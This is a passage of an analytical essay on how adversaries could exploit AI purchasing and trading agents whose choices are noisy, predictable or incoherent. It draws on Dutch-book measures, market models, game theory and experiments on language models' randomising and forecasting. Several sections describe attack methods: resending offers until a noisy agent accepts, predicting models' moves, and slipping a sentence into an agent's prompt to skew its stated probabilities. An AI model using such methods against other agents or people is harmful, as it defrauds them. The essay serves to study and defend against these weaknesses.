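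*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures a model's incoherence as the largest profit this kind of bettor could guarantee against probabilities the model has already stated. The bettor can bet for or against each event after seeing the probabilities, so random errors in either direction add to the profit. The paper caps total stakes at one, which halves the figures for a pair of tickets. On this scale, the noisy agent would score 0.028 on average and the constantly wrong one 0.05.

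A positive score therefore doesn't show whether a bettor could profit if he had to commit before seeing the quotes. An auditor could find out by running the same questions repeatedly. If the two probabilities add up to more than one in every run, the bettor could profit. If their sum is above one in some runs and below it in others, and averages one, he would need to see the quotes first.

### Buyers who ask one customer

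A random choice can also come from a stable procedure. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who observe one owner of a lottery and buy it if that owner did well. Two buyers facing the same lottery can make different choices because they observed different owners. Nobody can predict which of them will buy, but a seller who knows the procedure can design the lottery to exploit it.

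Suppose a paper supplier runs a pricing scheme that each month gives nine customers in ten a £1 rebate and charges the tenth, picked at random, an extra £20. Customers lose £1.10 a month on average. The firm's agent contacts one existing customer and joins if that customer came out ahead, so it joins 90% of the time, and the supplier expects to make 99p a month from each agent he approaches. If he raises the surcharge to £200, the same proportion of agents join, but his expected gain rises to £17.19.

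Larger samples protect the agent less here than they did with the bets. If the agent asked ten customers and took the average, it would join the original scheme only 35% of the time. But the supplier could change the scheme so that one customer in a thousand pays £2,000 and the rest get their £1. Customers would still lose about £1 on average, but 99% of agents that asked ten customers would hear only good reports. Averaging cancels errors that scatter evenly around the truth, but here the loss comes from a rare outcome that a small sample will probably miss.

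Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this exploitation can happen over time through speculative market trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2018) describes a related model by Spiegler of a market for quacks, healers whose treatments work no better than doing nothing. Patients rely on anecdotes about each healer and about people who went untreated. Suppose half of all patients recover anyway, and each patient hears one story about a healer and one about doing nothing. A quarter of patients will hear that the healer's patient recovered and the untreated one didn't, and they would pay for the worthless treatment if it costs less than a recovery is worth to them. With many healers and one story about each, the proportion approaches half.

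In these examples the agent's decision rule is stable and only the sample varies. An auditor who looked only at the purchases might classify the agent as noisy and conclude that a supplier could not target it. She would have to know how the agent gathers its evidence to see that a supplier could.

### Random orders in a market

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, shows that random traders can lose to someone who never deals with them directly and cannot see their orders. In his model, an insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy or sell random amounts. The insider and the noise traders place their orders at the same time. Market makers see only the total and set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total.

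Let the share's value v be normally distributed with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ, and let the noise traders' total order u have mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. In the single-round version, Kyle finds one equilibrium in which both the insider's order x and the price p follow linear rules:

x = (σᵤ/σᵥ)(v − p₀)

p = p₀ + (σᵥ/2σᵤ)(x + u)

The insider's expected profit is σᵥσᵤ/2. For example, suppose the share's expected value is £100 with a standard deviation of £10, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares. If the insider knows that the share is worth £110, he buys 100. His order raises the price by £5, so he expects to make £5 on each share, or £500 in total. This is also his average profit over all possible values of the share.

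The noise traders lose the same £500 on average, and the market makers break even. Kyle describes the noise traders as camouflage for the insider, because the market makers cannot tell whose order they are looking at. They therefore raise the price by 5p for every share in the total. When the noise traders buy 100 shares, they push the price up by £5 against themselves, and when they sell, they push it down, although their orders contain no information.

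Noise traders lose more when their trading is more random. If they double the size of their orders, the insider doubles his, prices are no more volatile than before, and his profit doubles. The same holds in the version of the model with many rounds of trading, where the insider reveals his information gradually and prices reflect all of it by the end.

The insider profits because the noise traders don't know what the share is worth, and he doesn't need to predict their orders. Without an insider, the market makers would learn nothing from the orders and would keep the price at £100, so random trading would cost nothing on average. *Insider trading with partially informed traders* (Aase, Bjuland and Øksendal, 2011) changes Kyle's model so that the noise traders' orders can be correlated with the true value. As that correlation rises, the insider's expected profit falls, reaching zero in the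 limit. An AI trading agent would therefore gain little protection from randomising its orders, and more from finding out what the shares are worth.

### Competition between sellers

A buyer's usual protection against an overpriced offer is a better offer from another seller, and this works well for some biases. Suppose an agent chooses without noise but overvalues all paper by £5, whoever supplies it. Two suppliers with the same costs will undercut each other until the price is close to cost, so the agent will pay no more than a buyer without this bias.

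Noise weakens this protection. Suppose the agent must buy from one of n identical suppliers and judges each one with logit noise of scale t. A supplier who charges slightly more than the others loses only some of his sales, because the agent sometimes picks him by mistake. The price settles at cost plus tn/(n − 1). With a noise scale of £2, the mark-up is £4 with two suppliers, £2.22 with ten, and still about £2 with a thousand.

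*Competition and Consumer Confusion* (Laibson and Gabaix, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion for normally distributed noise, where the mark-up falls only slowly as the number of firms grows. An industry with a million firms would keep a third of the mark-up of an industry with ten. When firms can also choose how confusing to make their products, they add unnecessary complexity, and they add more as competition increases. No firm can profitably educate consumers, since most of the benefit would go to the consumers themselves. *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion* (Chioveanu and Zhou) models sellers of identical goods who randomise how they present their prices and keep positive profits by making offers hard to compare.

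Rubinstein describes another of Spiegler's models, in which each seller chooses a range of possible prices, which can include negative ones. Consumers sample one price from each seller and choose the seller whose sampled price is lowest. Adding sellers spreads the prices out but leaves the average price unchanged.

The common claim about bias and noise holds up poorly in these markets. A seller may be able to make an agent noisier by writing a longer contract, so noise isn't only a property of the agent, as the claim assumes. And where sellers compete on price, a noisy buyer can end up paying more than a consistently biased one.

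### When noise protects

Noise can help an agent that already has a bias. The paper buyer pays up to £105 a box for the offer at the top of its list, a bias worth £5 a box to the supplier there. If we add logit noise with a scale of £2.50, the supplier's best price is still £105, but the agent accepts it only half the time and otherwise buys from its usual wholesaler at £100. The supplier's expected gain falls to £2.50. No other noise scale reduces the gain from a single offer as much, and a scale above about £13.60 raises it above the original £5.

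This protection disappears if the trader can resend a rejected offer. Suppose he wants to sell one box each morning and can try up to ten times. His best fixed price rises to about £108.80. The agent accepts it within ten tries on 86% of mornings, and he expects to gain about £7.60, around 50% more than he made from the noiseless agent. With four tries, his expected gain is already above £5. We would need records of real attacks to know whether people who attack deployed agents can retry this freely.

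Refused offers can also cost the trader money. In the swap with a noise scale of £2, he gives up if each offer costs him more than 56p to make. That might well stop a salesman who has to telephone, but not a program that sends messages for a fraction of a penny. Noise protects the agent better when the trader has to act first, as the bookmaker does. It can be a complete defence in some games where an opponent profits only by predicting the agent's next move.

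To limit retries, the firm could refuse all further offers from a supplier for the rest of the day once the agent has rejected one. The supplier could then make several sales in a day only by getting several acceptances in a row. This would be safer than storing the agent's first answer to each offer and returning it whenever the same offer comes in, which would make mistaken acceptances final as well as refusals. With stored answers, the supplier could vary some irrelevant detail until the agent accepted £108.80, then send that version every morning.

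## When an opponent tries to predict the agent

Noise costs an agent money when a trader can keep repeating offers. But randomness can completely protect the agent against an opponent who must commit to a guess before the agent moves and earns something only if the guess is right.

### The right probabilities

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin without seeing the other's. The matcher wins £1 if both coins show the same side and pays £1 if they differ. A firm is in a similar position to the matcher when a dishonest supplier has short-loaded one of two lorries and the firm's agent has time to check only one.

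Suppose the agent's opponent is the matcher. If the agent tosses a fair coin, the opponent wins half the rounds whatever he does, even if he knows exactly how the agent chooses. If the agent plays heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this plays heads every round. He wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, so the agent loses 20p a round on average.

Game theorists call a rule that assigns probabilities to moves a mixed strategy, and one that always makes the same move a pure strategy. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value v, the average amount the opponent earns when both sides play as well as they can. The exploitability of the agent's strategy s is how far the opponent's best reply beats that value:

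E(s) = maxᵣ u(r, s) − v

Here u(r, s) is the opponent's average payoff when he plays r against s. In matching pennies, v is zero, and an agent that plays heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|. That is 0.2 for a 60/40 mix and 1 for a pure strategy.

In some games, an agent that picks its moves at random can still be exploited if it picks each one equally often. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players split four points each round. A tie gives them 2 each, and a win gives the winner 3 and the loser 1, except that rock beats scissors 4 to 0. An agent that plays rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time holds any opponent to an average of 2 points a round. If it plays each move a third of the time instead, an opponent who always plays rock averages 2⅓ points.

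The agent's choices must also be independent of one another. If the agent strictly alternates between heads and tails, it plays heads half the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern wins every round. If the agent switches sides after 80% of rounds, the opponent can bet on a switch every time and make an average of 60p a round.

Inconsistency therefore does not in itself protect an agent. An agent that plays heads on nine runs out of ten is inconsistent, but it loses an average of 80p a round to an opponent who knows this. Tossing a fair coin is a stable decision rule, and a firm could publish it without losing anything. Even a deterministic program is safe if it reads its moves from a list of random numbers that the opponent has never seen.

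An opponent who doesn't know the mix needs many rounds to detect a small bias. If the agent plays a 60/40 mix, an opponent who watches 25 rounds and then bets on the more frequent side has an 85% chance of having picked the right one, and he expects to make 14p a round. After watching 101 rounds, he expects 19p. But if the agent plays one side 95% of the time, he expects 81p of the 90p available after watching a single round.

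### A capable agent with a stable delusion

Some predictable mistakes would harm an agent only if an adversary looked for them. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes the "Achilles Heel hypothesis", which says that even a superintelligent system may have a stable delusion about how to make decisions. The delusion would rarely show in ordinary use but would lead to obviously bad choices in situations an adversary set up.

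According to Casper, such a weakness has four properties. It is implantable, meaning that design or training can introduce it, and stable, meaning that it persists over time. It is also impairing, because it causes failures in niche situations, and subtle, because it does little or no harm to performance in typical ones.

One of his examples is causal decision theory, under which an agent judges each option only by what choosing it would cause. This is sensible for most purposes. But suppose a predictor with access to the agent's source code invites it to take one of two boxes or decline to play. The predictor has put −$1 (meaning the agent would owe a dollar) in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other.

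The agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. If it puts a probability q on the predictor having expected it to take box A, then it values the boxes as follows:

Box A: −q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 4q

Box B: −(1 − q) + 3q = 4q − 1

The two values add up to $2, so at least one box always looks worth $1 or more. The agent therefore plays and takes that box, and it loses $1 if the predictor is right. The same reasoning applies next time, so the agent will keep playing and losing.

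A coin that the predictor cannot foresee changes the result. The agent then gets −$1 half the time and $3 half the time, so an expected loss of $1 becomes an expected gain of $1. The coin needn't even be fair. If it lands on one side 60% of the time and the predictor knows this, the agent still makes 60 cents a round, and it breaks even at 75%. (Declining to play would also stop the losses, without any randomness.)

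Casper suggests how training could implant the delusion. An agent that learns only from the results of its own choices would find that playing costs it a dollar. If it also learns during training what the other box held, it sees every time that it could have had $3, and this pushes it towards causal decision theory.

He cautions that there is no special reason to expect an AI system to follow one coherent set of principles all the time, so developers would have to test for such weaknesses rather than assume they exist. He also cautions that a system that knew about its weakness might work around it. A causal decision theorist that could rewrite its own code before meeting the predictor would choose to drop the theory, so any successor it built might not have the flaw.

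The hypothesis rests on thought experiments. They make it plausible that a system can be very capable at ordinary tasks and still have a weakness of this kind, but they don't show that any real system does. Superhuman Go programs have since turned out to have a repeatable weakness, although it concerns their play rather than decision theory.

### Selling boxes with imperfect predictions

Casper's predictor is nearly infallible, but a much less accurate one can also exploit an agent. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an "Adversarial Offer" in which a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of holding $3, which makes it worth 75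 cents, and he loses 25 cents on average.

A causal decision theorist buys one anyway. He assigns probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the seller having expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ to her having expected him to buy nothing. For him, box 1 holds $3 with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. He expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box.

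The seller can profit with any prediction accuracy above 50% if she adjusts the prize. At 55%, for example, she could set it at $2.10 instead of $3. One of the boxes would still look worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, and the seller would keep 5.5 cents per sale on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, but on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. On Monday the buyer forecasts his own Tuesday choice as he would any other event, and he expects to lose 25 cents. So he pays, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest having a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes, since a Dutch book shouldn't depend on the bookmaker knowing more than the victim.

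This assumes the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict. If he chose by tossing a fair coin, he would pick a full box at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this but argue that it doesn't solve the problem for causal decision theory. Under the theory, tossing the coin is never strictly better than choosing a box directly, because a toss between two boxes can't look better than the better-looking box. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows the theory, and the seller can still predict him.

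The seller might also punish randomness. Suppose she can see the buyer toss a coin and empties both boxes when he does. He now loses money by tossing, so he goes back to choosing a box by reasoning, and she can predict him again. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that observing whether someone randomises is at least as realistic as predicting a choice. That may be true of a person tossing a coin, but a supplier who exchanges messages with a firm's software would find it harder to detect a random draw on the firm's server.

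In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the argument uses the wrong version of the theory. As the buyer leans towards box 1, he becomes more confident that it is empty, so box 2 starts to look better, and the reverse happens if he leans towards box 2. Schwarz holds that an option must look best at the time of choice, so the buyer can't settle on buying either box or on buying nothing, and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If she can foresee it, the theory gives no stable recommendation, though Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box.

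Oesterheld and Conitzer had considered a similar version of the theory, but they want one that also works for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable. Both sides agree that an unpredictable tie-breaker would protect the buyer, but they disagree about whether a theory of rational choice may assume the buyer has one. Whether software has one depends on how it is engineered. A program has no such tie-breaker if the seller knows its code and the source of its random numbers.

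Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in which an agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. Whatever the predictor has predicted, it arranges the contents so that the next box holds $100 more than the agent's own, so causal reasoning always favours the swap. But an agent that predictably swaps ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an agent that never swaps breaks even. In his abstract on PhilArchive, Gallow mentions "exploitable behavior and long-run poverty" but urges caution about the lesson. Schwarz answers that the set-up favours agents that do not follow causal decision theory, because the predictor gives them better boxes.

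The buyer can also defend himself without a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would buy neither box if he followed evidential decision theory, which judges an option by what choosing it would indicate. He would also buy neither if he followed a cautious rule of considering several probability distributions and judging each box by the one that is worst for it.

### Can language models mix?

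People are fairly easy to predict in games like rock-paper-scissors. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of it by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Language models may be predictable too. Sampling makes each answer partly random, but the odds come from the model's logits, which need not match the mix of moves that the game requires.

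*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 against an adversary that could read the model's probabilities for its next move. The "base" model had learned only to continue text, while the "aligned" versions had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The adversary played whatever beat the model's most likely move in rock-paper-scissors and searched its most likely hiding place in hide-and-seek. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors at temperature 1.

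The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds for the larger models, and how far each falls short of the value of the game.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Shortfall | Hide-and-seek | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 0 |
| Base | −15.0 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 20.4 |
| Tulu-SFT | −21.3 | 21.3 | 6.2 | 65.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −33.6 | 33.6 | −33.6 | 105.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | 50.1 | −38.0 | 109.4 |

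At £1 a round, Llama-Instruct would lose about 50p a round at rock-paper-scissors to an adversary that could read its probabilities. This adversary looked only one move ahead, so one that looked further might have won more. West and Potts also found that the aligned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. Most real opponents can't read a model's probabilities and would have to estimate them from its past play.

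Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He used a lopsided form of matching pennies in which one prize varies. With that prize at $800, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
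| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

In equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy, Row must make Column indifferent between Left and Right. Row does this by playing Top half the time, whatever the size of Row's own prize. Column must also make Row's two options equally good for Row, which means playing Left only one time in eight.

When the six models reasoned before answering, they all played Top far too often as Row, choosing it in 95% to 99.7% of replies at the $800 prize. Human subjects in the original 2001 experiment chose Top 96% of the time. A Column player who expected this could always play Right and make nearly $200 a round, compared with $150 in equilibrium. Row would then make little more than $100, compared with $187.50.

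Cutting the big prize to $200 makes the game symmetrical. In this version, Google's Gemma 4 31B, playing Row, chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other models did so almost every time. The models' total choices came out close to 50/50 only because Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. An opponent who knew the order could predict nearly every move.

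The models could often work out the right mix. Foster read a sample of replies from the games with larger prizes, and in all 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Haiku as Column, the model computed the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. Yang and Zhang (2025) report in *Failure to Mix* that, in their own asymmetric version of matching pennies, models also worked out the correct strategy but failed to carry it out.

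Choosing one action is not a mistake in a single round, because in equilibrium both actions have the same expected payoff. But the same model tends to make the same choice in separate conversations. As Foster points out, an opponent who has played against one firm's agent may therefore know how to beat another firm's agent built on the same model.

Foster also tested whether the models could carry out a mix without having to choose it, using a task with no opponent in which the prompt stated the probabilities. When told to choose one option with a probability such as two-thirds, the reasoning models almost always chose the likelier option. Haiku and Gemini never chose the other, and Luna did so in 6 of 960 replies. When told to split evenly, Luna chose the option named in the prompt 84% of the time, which would cost it 68p a round in ordinary matching pennies. Gemini chose that option 51%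 of the time overall, but 35% when it was listed first and 67% when it was listed second. An opponent who knew the order could make 30p or more a round.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. It pushed choices in the game towards 50/50, which suits Row but is wrong for Column whenever the big prize exceeds $200. In the task with stated probabilities, none of the three models whose temperature Foster could control matched the targets at any setting.

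The models behaved differently when they could see their previous choices. Asked for an even split over ten decisions, five of the six chose the option named in the prompt 49% to 55% of the time, but they did so by switching options from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time. An opponent who bet on a switch would earn 60p to 98p a round. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48 sequences.

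A model must also recognise when to randomise. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Lingyu Yang, 2025) tests this decision separately from the ability to produce random choices, using a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race. Weaker models behaved much the same way whatever the prompt said. Stronger models randomised more, especially when the prompt told them that uniform play was the equilibrium, but they stopped randomising against weaker opponents to exploit their patterns. This can be good play, since uniform play earns nothing extra from a bad opponent, but a clever opponent could play badly at first to draw the model away from randomising.

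### Supplying the randomness

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a remedy that runs entirely inside the model. The prompt tells the model to write a random string first and then use it to make the choice. The model might add up the numerical codes of the characters and pick one move if the total is even and another if it is odd. Suppose each character has a 60% chance of an even code, independently of the others. One character gives a 60/40 mix, two give 52/48, and three give 50.4/49.6, so a long string can bring the mix close to 50/50 even though each character is biased.

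In tests on five models and five target distributions, this method brought the models' choices closer to the target in 24 of the 25 cases, usually by a wide margin. The exception was an even two-way choice on which the model was already accurate. The method depends on the string varying from run to run and on the opponent not seeing it before moving.

Foster gave his models an outside random-number tool instead. In the task with stated probabilities, their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about what chance would produce. In the game, the tool helped less because the models could choose not to use it. Gemma called it in 98% of decisions when the big prize was $200 but in only 7% when the prize was larger. Nvidia's Nemotron called it in 94% of decisions with the larger prizes, but it still played the wrong mix as Column.

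To estimate what an opponent could gain, Foster split the replies to each prompt in half, found the best fixed response to one half and tested it on the other half. With the tool available, this response earned 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. He found no statistically clear gain against Haiku and Luna, which used the tool in most decisions. He did not test a live opponent and leaves open whether one would learn to exploit these habits.

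An opponent can also gain in this game without the agent losing, because the game is not zero-sum when the big prize exceeds $200. If the prize is $800 and Column plays Left half the time, Row can average $450 by always playing Top, while Column still averages its usual $150.

When the right mix is known, Foster recommends stating it in the instructions and supplying the tool. A firm could go further and have ordinary code make the random draw and carry out the move, so that the model cannot override the result. For the two lorries, this would take one line of code, and the agent would only have to count the boxes.

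## Experiments on stated probabilities

Without placing any bets, researchers can calculate how much guaranteed profit a bookmaker could make against a set of stated probabilities, as long as they know how the events are logically related. Andrews and Sarkar did this for 15 language models in 365,100 queries about share prices. Some of their follow-up tests help show whether contradictions between the probabilities come from noise, wording or errors that repeat.

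### Fourteen questions about one share

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two shares for each date, giving 100 "stock-days". Each prompt listed the share's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and left out the company's name. The model had to state the probability that the next day's return, on the same scale, would fall in a given range.

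The four basic ranges were below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain (four single ranges, six pairs and four triples). The model got each of the 14 questions in a separate session, as if different users had asked them, so it could not check one answer against another.

A linear program, a standard method for finding the best value of a sum under fixed limits, then finds the most profitable set of bets against the 14 answers. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return lands in range j, and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake meaning a bet against it. His guaranteed profit is

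L(p) = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The inner minimum picks the range that is worst for him, and the outer maximum picks the stakes that make this worst case as good as possible. Limiting the total stakes stops him from multiplying his profit by betting more.

In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. In another session it gave 0.8167 for the full range from −1 to 1, although its first two answers add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy tickets that pay £1 on each of the two narrow ranges for a total of 78.33p and sell one on the full range for 81.67p. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, so he keeps 3.34p. Divided across the three £1 tickets, his profit is 0.0111 per unit staked.

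L(p) also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Andrews and Sarkar show that it is the smallest d for which all the answers can be made coherent by changing each by at most d. In the example, raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide one by the same amount removes the contradiction.

The three answers also equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model may have been counting how many of the 60 listed returns fell in each range and miscounted, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49.

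### A hundredfold spread

A bettor would lock in the lowest average profit against OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS-120B, 0.0021 per unit staked, and the highest against Mistral Small 3.2, 0.1994. On £100 of tickets, those profits would be 21p and almost £20. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but a firm that compared models on accuracy alone could easily miss a large difference in how much a bookmaker could take from them.

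Questions that connect several events made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two shares at once, such as whether A would fall sharply while B rose, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Part of this increase was inevitable, because extra events can only give a bettor more options. They therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about share A alone and four about A and B together. In the "linked" sets, the four joint events covered every way in which A could land in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. The joint events in the "dispersed" sets did not have this property. Profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test with two days instead of two shares.

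### Noise, bias or wording?

Fourteen of the models answered each question only once, so the main results do not show whether the same bets would work again or how much of Mistral's 0.1994 would recur. Andrews and Sarkar looked into the source of the errors only for GPT-OSS-120B, by varying how they asked the 14 questions.

| Change to the questions | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one prompt | Falls almost to zero |
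| An event and its complement together | Falls |
| Two less closely related events together | Rises |
| Frequencies of past returns supplied | Falls |
| Instruction to count past returns, then use judgement | Rises sharply |
| Company's name added | Rises slightly |
| Company's name and a news headline added | Rises sharply |
| Irrelevant remark added | Usually rises, by up to about ten times |

Andrews and Sarkar tested for noise by asking the model each question five times. It gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging the five answers before looking for bets reduced the profit only modestly. They infer that randomness does not seem to be the main cause.

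The averaging test is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Averaging reduces the bettor's profit when errors in different runs cancel out, but not when a model makes an occasional error that other runs don't offset. Suppose a model gives 0.60 and 0.40 for an event and its complement in four runs, and 0.64 and 0.40 in the fifth. The bettor makes 0.02 in the fifth run and nothing in the others, or 0.004 per run on average. Averaging the answers first gives 0.608 and 0.40, and the bettor still makes 0.004.

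Slips of this kind could explain most of GPT-OSS-120B's small score. About 70 of the 1,400 questions did not get the same answer all five times. If each of these had one wrong answer, off by two sixtieths, and all the other answers were coherent, the average profit would be about 0.0023, close to the 0.0021 that Andrews and Sarkar found. Replacing each set of five answers with the most common one would test this, since it would remove rare slips but leave repeated errors in place.

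The evidence that stated probabilities depend on wording is stronger. In one set of tests, the prompt included a note from the person asking for the forecast. A note mentioning a morning coffee and another saying the writer's phone battery was at 70% both raised the guaranteed profit. The largest increases came from a note that expressed optimism and one whose writer admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

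Each note was the same in all 14 prompts, so it must have changed the answers by inconsistent amounts. A number in a note could do this by pulling every answer towards it. If a model would otherwise say 0.40 for an event and 0.60 for its complement, and each answer moves a tenth of the way to 0.70, it will say 0.43 and 0.61. These add up to 1.04, so a bettor can make a guaranteed profit of 0.02 per unit staked, about ten times the model's usual figure. Evidence should move a forecaster from one coherent set of probabilities to another, so the inconsistency would be an error even if optimism about a share is weak evidence that it will rise.

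The 95% repetition rate was measured on prompts without these notes, so a note may also have made the answers more variable. Either way, whoever wrote the note would have changed how much a bettor could take. A supplier who can put a sentence into the paper firm's prompt, for instance in an offer, may be able to do the same.

When the model saw all 14 questions at once, the remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. So it could give consistent answers, and it contradicted itself mainly when it answered each question alone. This also suggests that its answers depend on wording, because the probability of an event determines the probability of its complement. A model that answers 0.43 for an event and 0.61 for its complement has in effect given the event two probabilities, 0.43 and 0.39, depending on how the question was worded.

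The model's forecasts for the next day were more coherent when the prompt's introduction mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two.

These follow-up tests cover only share returns and only one model, which Andrews and Sarkar picked because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. The "profits" measure contradictions between the model's answers. No money changed hands, and nobody could trade on those contradictions.

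### Questions about real events

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions about politics, economics and other news from forecasting websites and news articles, and had GPT-4o generate logically related ones. Each of their ten checks tests one rule, for example that the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to one.

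They also measure incoherence by a guaranteed profit, but the bettor faces a different kind of market. He trades with a logarithmic market maker, a program that sets prices and lets traders move them. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives log p′ − log p dollars if the event happens, and loses money if he has moved the price the wrong way. Suppose a model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The bettor moves the two prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to one, and collects about one cent whatever happens. For an event stated at a and its negation at b, the guaranteed profit is

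V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This logarithmic measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both totals are off by 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program gives both pairs a score of 0.05, whereas the logarithmic measure gives 0.010 to the first and 0.057 to the second. The linear program has the advantage of using every logical relation among a set of events at once, which matters because a model can pass each of the ten checks and still give answers that contradict one another when taken together.

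Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed often on both sets of questions.

| Rule | Failed, forecasting sites | Failed, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two phrasings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| If P implies Q, then P is no likelier than Q | 27% | 18% |
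| P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 65% | 57% |
| P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 41% | 66% |

Without a control group of identical questions, we can't tell how much of the apparent effect of wording in the second row is noise. Paleka and colleagues allow for noise by using a measure that grows gradually with the size of a contradiction.

Coherence was again related to accuracy, though unevenly. Across the models tested, the correlation with the Brier score for the conditional-probability rule was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, so an overseer who used only those two could be badly misled.

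In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B the same questions in separate chats and in a single chat. The questions covered 30 scenarios about future events. In separate chats, the answers contained a contradiction in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the share of scenarios with a contradiction fell to 10% for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma.

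Some of the contradictions were large. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. A bookmaker who sold Gemini a £1 ticket on each outcome at those prices would make 23p either way. Gemini also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. A bookmaker could buy a £1 ticket on the first outcome from Gemini for 60p and sell it one on the second for 80p. He would make £1.20 if Russia controlled at least 70% but less than 75%, and 20p otherwise.

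Filbry and colleagues counted every contradiction, however small, and sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. A model whose answers varied randomly by a few points would therefore fail often even if wording had no effect on it. Their published examples are mostly round numbers with gaps of 5 to 30 points, so small random variations are unlikely to explain them all. But the share due to noise is unknown because they didn't repeat identical questions. In both this test and Andrews and Sarkar's single-prompt test, models contradicted themselves much less when they could see their other answers.

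### Coherent answers to the wrong sum

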